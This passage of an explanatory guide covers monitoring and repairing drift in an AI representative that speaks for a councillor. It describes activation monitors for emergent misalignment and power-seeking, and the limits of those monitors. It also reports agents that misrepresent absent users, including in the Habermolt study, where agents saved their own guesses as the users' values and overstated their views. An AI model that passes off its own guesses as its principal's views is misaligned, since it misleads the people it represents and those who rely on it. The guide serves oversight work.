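The reading for a new response is how far its activations *h* extend along the direction *v*, which is *h* · *v* / ‖*v*‖. For altruism, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) had another model rate responses from 0 to 100 and used only pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

The original persona vectors covered traits such as sycophancy and the tendency to invent facts, and could detect changes in behaviour caused by fine-tuning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking. The researchers recorded the activations of four models on 115 neutral prompts during fine-tuning, and used the changes to predict whether each model had become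 dangerous. On new training datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The researchers warn that the monitor may need recalibrating for a different model or training method.

Internal readings can reveal changes that don't show in a model's answers. Kaplan's 75% harmful model gave normal answers with reasoning on, but its reading for power-seeking had already moved 71% of the way to the fully harmful model's. However, training on correct advice alone had also moved this reading, without making the model's behaviour worse, and that shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful advice. An operator who set an alarm on this reading might get a false alarm after every routine update.

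Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in models' activations that separates the usual assistant character from other characters. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activations of the roles from those of the default assistant. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it when talking with emotionally vulnerable users or having philosophical discussions about AI. Models further from the assistant end were more likely to comply with a harmful request in the next message, although the correlation was moderate.

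This axis measures distance from an assistant, not from the councillor. Requests to write in a particular person's voice were among those that moved the models away from the assistant end, so a representative that speaks in her voice may be some distance from it even when it is completely faithful to her. Distance also doesn't show which character the model has adopted. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and a councillor who supports rent control could be as far away as one who opposes it.

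The position on the axis also depended mainly on the user's latest message, so an operator can learn little about lasting change from a reading taken in one conversation. Lu and colleagues leave connecting model internals to profiles of preferences and values for future work.

Other research measures something closer to opinions. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. A randomly chosen Republican tweet scored further towards the Republican end than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94.5% of the time. Scoring a representative's statements this way might show that it had started to sound more partisan. But the score tracks party, so it could miss a change in the councillor's view on rent limits in older buildings if she hadn't moved towards either party.

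Researchers have also derived directions from individual people's data, but to steer a model rather than check it. *SteerX* (2025) builds directions from a user's past responses to personalise new responses. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) updates directions when a user rejects or ignores an assistant's suggestions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) includes public figures among the 50 behaviours it tries to produce. None of these studies shows that an internal reading tracks one person's changing opinions or detects when a model stops expressing them.

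Researchers could test this directly with an open-weight model. They could compute a direction from statements for and against rent control, then check whether it predicts the representative's answers to held-out questions. They would have to repeat this for every important topic and every new base model. Until someone does this, an operator with access to activations can run the probe set early when a reading changes suddenly. Operators who reach the model only through a vendor's interface usually can't read its activations, but testing with reasoning off gave Kaplan much of the same information.

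## Tracing a change, asking the person and correcting the record

Suppose the weekly test raises an alarm on rent control. In January, the councillor's representative gave her position (rent limits only in older buildings) in 90% of its answers. In June, it gave that position in only 60%, and a second run confirmed the drop. Until the operator finds the cause, the representative should answer questions about rent control only by quoting her last confirmed statement, with its date, and the operator should stop the system from saving anything new on the subject.

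### Finding the version that changed the answer

The operator first needs old copies of the memory. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a service that saves an unchangeable copy of a memory file every time the file changes. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the service's log also shows which agent and session a memory came from.

The service may delete versions after 30 days, although it always keeps the most recent ones. Thirty days is too short for slow drift, because the cumulative chart takes about eight weeks on average to detect a lasting fall of 1.5 points, and by then the earlier version may be gone. A file that seldom changes may keep its old versions, but a profile that the system rewrites several times a day is likely to lose them. The operator should therefore export a dated copy of the whole memory every day.

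With 180 daily copies, the operator can find the change by repeatedly halving the period to search. If the copy from the middle of the period gives the councillor's position about 90% of the time, the change came later, and if it gives about 60%, the change came earlier. Eight such tests narrow the search to one day. With 40 answers per test, one test could still point to the wrong half by chance, so the operator should retest the copies on either side of the supposed change with more answers.

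Halving works only if the answer changed in one step. If it changed a little every week, the search will still end at some date, but nothing special happened on that date. The operator can test every tenth copy first to see whether the change was sudden or gradual.

### Removing entries one at a time

Once the operator knows the day, comparing the two copies gives a list of new or rewritten entries. The next step is to remove each suspect from a test copy and ask the question again. Suppose entry A reads "open to limits in all buildings", and entry B is a later summary that repeats it:

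| Memory used in the test | Answers giving the councillor's position |
| --- | --- |
| June memory, complete | 60% |
| June memory without A | 61% |
| June memory without B | 62% |
| June memory without A and B | 88% |
| January memory | 90% |
| January memory with A added | 63% |

Removing only one of the two entries changes almost nothing, because the other still supplies the false view. Adding the suspected entries to the January memory one at a time reveals such duplicates.

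Adding entries one at a time has the opposite weakness, because it misses entries that change the answer only in combination. For example, one entry might read "follows the housing committee on rents" and another "the housing committee wants limits everywhere". Together they change the answer, and removing either one restores the original. An operator who tries both methods will catch duplicates and simple pairs, but larger combinations take more tests.

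The search index can make these results hard to interpret. If the system always puts ten passages into the input, removing one makes room for another, which may be just as misleading. The operator should record which passages reached the model in each test.

### Reading the conversations behind an entry

An entry that changes the answer may still be true. The councillor may have told the representative in May that she now wants limits everywhere. To find out, the operator has to read the conversation the entry came from, which is possible only if the system recorded which conversation that was.

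The original can also reveal a mistake in the entry. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write lessons from past tasks. One lesson said that a household task was complete once an object lay beside a lit lamp, but the record of the task the agent had learned this from contradicted it.

They examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared the failed and successful runs and sorted the causes:

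| Cause of the failure | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent followed a wrong lesson | 70 | 20% |
| It applied a valid lesson where it didn't belong | 41 | 12% |
| It misused a valid lesson | 45 | 13% |
| It followed one lesson and missed a better one | 28 | 8% |
| No visible link to memory | 171 | 48% |

Only a fifth of the failures came from a wrong entry, so an operator who looks only for wrong entries could miss the cause. For example, an accurate record of the councillor's remark that she would exempt one charity's flats could still lead the representative to offer a developer the same exemption. Nearly half the failures had no visible link to any entry, partly because agents act differently from run to run.

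Lee and colleagues then gave agents access to the original records behind their lessons. Agents with only the lessons failed 6.5% of the tasks they had usually solved without memory, compared with 4.5% for agents that also had the records. Agents rerun without any memory failed 9.7% of these tasks by chance. The tasks were household chores, shopping and similar work, where success is easy to define.

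Automatic tracing is still unreliable. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded how information moved through four memory systems, from the original message to the final answer. They collected 160 wrong answers and had people identify the first operation responsible for each. With GPT-5.4, a method that searched the log by keyword found that operation in 46% of cases, and one that followed the information from step to step found it in 38%. On a subset of the cases, the step-by-step method improved from 44% to 58% when it was also given the relevant original messages and a description of the system.

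Tracing a mistake is difficult because it can occur long before it affects an answer. In one system, Mem0, some updates changed a memory's date but not its content. In a representative, that could make a view the councillor stated in January look like one she stated in June. Both methods also start from the correct answer, which only the councillor can supply when the question is about her views.

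Even imperfect tracing can help with repairs. Deng, Zhong and colleagues used it to choose which of Mem0's instructions an automatic tool should rewrite, and Mem0's test score rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting without tracing lowered the score to 44.7%.

### When the change lies in the weights

If the representative still gives the wrong answer with its January memory, the operator has no memory entry to remove. The cause may be the adapter, the vendor's model or both. If the base model stayed the same, an operator who kept every adapter can run the halving search on them to find the round of training after which the answer changed.

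That identifies a set of training conversations, perhaps several hundred, but not which one caused the change. The operator could retrain without those conversations and see whether the answer returns to what it was. But two training runs on the same data can give different results, so each comparison needs several runs. The change may also come from many mildly misleading conversations, none of which matters much alone. Reading the conversations can suggest a cause but can't prove it, since a conversation about planning may have shifted the answer on rents.

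The practical repair is usually to go back to an earlier adapter or train a new one on statements the councillor has confirmed. If the vendor changed the base model and withdrew the old one, the operator can't go back to an earlier adapter. Putting her exact position in every input may correct the answer, but the tendency remains in the weights and could reappear when that text is missing.

### Habermolt

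All this depends on someone knowing what the councillor thinks. *Habermolt* gives the clearest account of what happened when a working system relied on the people it represented to notice its mistakes. Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on political, social and ethical questions for absent users. By May 2026 the website had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

Each user's agent interviews the user, chooses what to record in a single free-text memory, and uses that memory in every deliberation. Users can also connect an agent they run elsewhere with OpenClaw.

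On a schedule set by the user, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that its memory is sufficient. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences, ranks the proposed consensus statements and may propose one itself. The site then picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs. The user doesn't have to know that the deliberation exists. The user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case the agent first interviews the user about the topic.

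The instructions for the scheduled runs also require the agent to save anything new about its user's values. The user is absent during these runs, so the only new evidence is any disapproval the user left earlier. Anything else the agent saves could be its own guess, as in the example of the tax on empty homes.

Once a week, the site emails each user about one of the agent's recent actions. A language model compares the stored memory with every action the user hasn't reviewed and scores each action's risk of misrepresenting the user. The riskiest action becomes the email's headline, with a link to a page where the user can edit or withdraw the opinion, or ask the agent to rewrite it.

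### How alike the opinions were

The *Habermolt* researchers measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, using the cosine between their embeddings:

| How the opinion came about | Average similarity | Opinions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site's agent wrote it from memory, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| An agent run elsewhere submitted it | 0.747 | 107 |
| The agent interviewed the user on the topic first | 0.649 | 33 |

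In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without the user began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is", perhaps because the base model's opinions filled gaps in the agents' memories.

Similarity is only indirect evidence of misrepresentation. People who agree with each other should have similar opinions, and nobody asked these users whether the opinions were theirs. Embeddings also reflect wording, and the site's instructions call for a clear claim in the first sentence of an opinion and the strongest reason in the second. The 33 interview opinions came from users who chose to discuss a topic in depth and who may have had more distinctive views on it from the start.

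### Who corrected their agent, and what they changed

Of the 91 users whose Habermolt agent had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so an operator can't treat a lack of revisions as approval.

The site recorded more detail when users told their agent what was wrong. This record contains 15 criticisms from 12 exchanges, nine of which ended with the user saving a new version. About half followed a one-off email in which the researchers had hand-picked risky actions, so they don't show how often people make such corrections unprompted.

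Some users weakened claims that were too strong. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another changed "always expose" to "generally expose", with an exception for national security. The site's instructions may have contributed to the overstatement, because they forbid phrases such as "however" and "on the other hand". A representative under the same instructions might turn the councillor's support for limits in older buildings into support for rent control.

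Other users added a position that their agent had left out, or asked for simpler language. The rewriting sometimes failed. When one user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, the agent conceded the point but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up. Users had also made substantial changes by hand in two of the nine saved versions.

Corrections usually updated the agent's memory, which affected its later opinions, but they did not change opinions it had already submitted in similar deliberations. The user had to find and revise each of those separately, so a more active agent created more work. The researchers suggest dividing the memory into separate entries and linking each entry to the contributions it shaped.

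### Asking the principal

Since so few Habermolt users made corrections, the operator should ask the councillor specific questions instead of waiting for her to inspect the representative's work. Three questions are probably enough, and they should come through a channel she already uses, perhaps in a short weekly message.

The operator can choose them by multiplying what is at stake by the chance that the representative is wrong. The stakes can be the points she gave each topic before launch. The chance is a rough estimate, which should be higher if repeated answers disagree, if the live and frozen versions differ, or if the view rests on something she never said herself. For example:

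| Question | Stakes | Chance of error | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does she support a tax on empty homes? | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Which buildings should have rent limits? | 40 | 15% | 6 |
| Should the council raise parking charges? | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Does she back a named colleague for leader? | 30 | 5% | 1.5 |

The operator would ask the first two and draw the third at random from the remaining topics. Without the random question, an error wrongly estimated to be unlikely could go unnoticed for months.

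The councillor should write her answer before she sees the representative's, so that its wording doesn't influence hers. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), an interview study that includes agents for household energy decisions, warns that taking part in an agent's design may lead people to overtrust it. Besides asking participants how well their agents represented them, the researcher planned to give participants and agents the same survey questions and compare their answers. A councillor who helped write her representative's profile needs the same comparison.

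She then sees both answers and says why they differ. The *Habermolt* paper proposes separating "my agent got this wrong" from "I have changed my mind", because the site couldn't tell them apart. The two need different repairs:

| Her explanation | What the operator does with the record | What happens to earlier statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It got me wrong" | Corrects the entry and looks for the cause | Corrects them back to the date when the error began |
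| "I changed my mind" | Adds the new view with its date and keeps the old one as history | Leaves them as accurate for their time, but tells anyone still relying on them |
| "I haven't made up my mind" | Records that she has no settled view | Corrects any that gave her a firm position |

If the operator mistook a change of mind for an error, they would look for a fault that doesn't exist. The opposite mistake would leave a real fault in place and add to the person's history a view she never held.

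A single mismatch may also come from her own inconsistency, so on an important subject the representative should quote her past statements, with their dates, until she confirms her answer.

### Can a language model judge misrepresentation?

Habermolt's weekly email depends on a model that compares an agent's actions with its memory of the user. Suppose the councillor wants rent limits only in older buildings, but her representative's memory now reads "supports rent control". If the model treats this memory as correct, it will give a low risk score to the statement that she supports rent control everywhere. If an accurate statement from January is still waiting for review, the model may flag that one instead. The *Habermolt* paper gives no accuracy figure for this model.

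Studies of similar judges can provide weaker evidence for this purpose than they appear to. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students compared pairs of answers and chose the one that was more personalised and useful. A language model agreed with the majority in 90% of cases. But the students and the model were reading the same profile, so they could have agreed just as often if it had been wrong about the person.

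*The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which examines how models invent facts about users, tested its judge in a similar way. Without seeing the judge's labels, a person labelled 400 claims using the same known facts about each user. This is a suitable test of whether a claim follows from a record, but not of whether the record is true.

Judges also make mistakes when the record is genuine. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether judges could tell when an answer used too much personal information, too little, or the wrong information, and found them unreliable overall. Some cited real evidence from the user's history but misjudged how widely it applied or how much it mattered. In the councillor's case, a judge might quote her remark about one charity's flats as proof that she favours exemptions in general.

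Human and model judgements differed most on answers that used too little information about the person. That is a serious weakness here, because a representative that has lost the councillor's view often gives this kind of generic answer. Flagging every answer would not solve the problem. In the same tests, a rule that always reported an answer as using too much personal information would have recognised 67.7% of the errors but also flagged every good answer.

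Using several judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 90% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a majority accuracy of only 82%. If three judges read the same false memory, their errors would be highly correlated in the cases that matter. The paper also found that one of the stronger models changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers appeared in the opposite order.

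An operator can still use a judge to decide which answers the councillor should look at first. The judge should compare each answer with her original dated statements, kept in a file that the representative can't edit, and quote the words that support or contradict it. If it finds no such words, it should send her the answer marked as unsupported. The random weekly question also tests the judge. If she finds errors about as often in the random answers as in those the judge flags, its scores aren't helping her find errors.

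### Rolling the memory back

Suppose the tracing leads to a conversation in May, and the councillor confirms that the representative got her wrong. The operator can delete the false entry or restore the whole memory to an earlier date.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the second option. The system saves a snapshot of the entire memory at every change, and a user can ask in ordinary language to undo something. It then finds the matching snapshot and makes it the only version the agent can read, so the agent should answer as if the later conversations had never happened. Su and colleagues report that this worked substantially better than prompting or retrieval alone when agents had to answer questions and summarise events as of an earlier date.

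Google's Vertex AI can instead restore a single entry. This discards less but may not be enough, because the false view may already have spread to summaries and other entries. A full rollback removes all of those at once, but it also removes everything else the system learned after the snapshot. If the system has saved 400 entries since then and six are false or derived from the false one, the rollback also discards 394 sound ones. The representative would go back to telling tenants that the councillor holds her advice sessions on Tuesdays, and it might revive a view on parking that she has since dropped.

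With good provenance, the operator can avoid most of this loss by restoring the earlier snapshot on a test copy, then adding back checked facts and views that the councillor has confirmed. The system should rewrite any affected summaries from the original conversations, leaving out the conversation that caused the error, since summarising the old summaries could bring the error back. A full rollback is safer if there is no provenance or if someone planted many false entries.

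Rollback only affects the memory. Su and colleagues don't try to undo side effects in outside systems, such as an email the agent has already sent. Rollback also leaves the model weights unchanged, so the operator has to remove the bad conversation from future training data and check whether an adapter has already been trained on it.

### Checking the repair

The operator should first ask a test copy the affected question many times, then ask it about related subjects and decisions, such as the case of the developer who wants an exemption. A repair that restores "limits in older buildings" might also make the representative reject exemptions the councillor would accept. The full test should use the version of the probe set that wasn't used to find the fault.

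The operator also has to repeat the test after the next consolidation, because if the conversation is still in the log, the system may summarise it again and save the same false line. A visitor's stored profile may also contain a copy of that line. Anthropic's service lets the operator attach a memory store as read-only, which keeps the representative from overwriting the councillor's confirmed positions. It also lets the operator erase the content of an old version while keeping the record that it was changed, so nobody can later restore the false entry by accident.

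### Telling people who relied on the old answer

Correcting the representative doesn't correct what people already believe from talking to it. Suppose the error lasted 30 days and the representative had 100 conversations a day, 5% of them about rent control. That makes 150 conversations about rent control. At 60% accuracy, about 60 of them contained a wrong answer, 45 more than at the January rate. Someone can read all 150 and find the wrong answers.

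Notices are most urgent for those who may act on the answer, such as a landlord deciding whether to sell, a journalist preparing an article or another person's AI agent that has recorded an agreement. The notice should give the date, the wrong statement and the councillor's actual position, and ask whether the person has already acted on the answer. If she has changed her mind since the answer was given, the notice should say so, because calling the old answer a mistake would also misrepresent her. Some visitors won't have left an address, so the page where people talk to the representative should also carry the correction.

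If many people received a false answer, the councillor should approve the notice herself, so that the apology isn't left to the system that misrepresented her.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A wrong answer can also have legal consequences. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a page linked in the same reply ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and later asked the airline to refund the difference in fare, but it refused.

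The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

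A year before the decision, Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. A later correction didn't undo the loss the earlier answer had caused.

The futurist Thomas Frey applies the case to personal AI copies and expects the world to hold people responsible for what their copies promise. The decision is narrower. The company owed a duty of care because of its relationship with its customer, and the false statement was about its own refund rules. The tribunal had no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was, and didn't consider chatbots that learn or that speak for an individual.

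The reasoning fits best when a business uses a representative to deal with customers, for example if a coach's chatbot promises a paying client a refund the coach doesn't offer. A tenant who asks the councillor's representative for the councillor's opinion pays nothing and might not be owed a duty of care. The tenant would also have to prove a loss. Courts elsewhere may apply different rules. But an operator who knows the representative is giving wrong answers and leaves it running would find it hard to argue that they took reasonable care.

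### Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

European law directly addresses one source of drift. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, which sets out the AI Act's accuracy and robustness rules for high-risk systems, covers those that keep learning once in use. Their developers must remove or minimise the risk that possibly biased output feeds back into later input, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

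A representative that saves its own guesses and later treats them as its principal's views has this kind of loop. The paragraph also requires resilience to errors from interaction with people or other systems, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve it. A tested rollback could be part of such a plan. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the article as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance and discuss difficulties in applying it.

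The duty covers only high-risk systems, and it doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

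Whether a representative is high-risk therefore depends on its job. A manager's representative that ranks job applicants and learns from its earlier rankings would probably fall under the employment category. A podcast host's chatbot that gives business advice probably would not. The councillor's representative is unlikely to be high-risk while it only explains her views to tenants, but the Act's list also includes systems intended to influence how people vote. She should get legal advice before using it in an election campaign.
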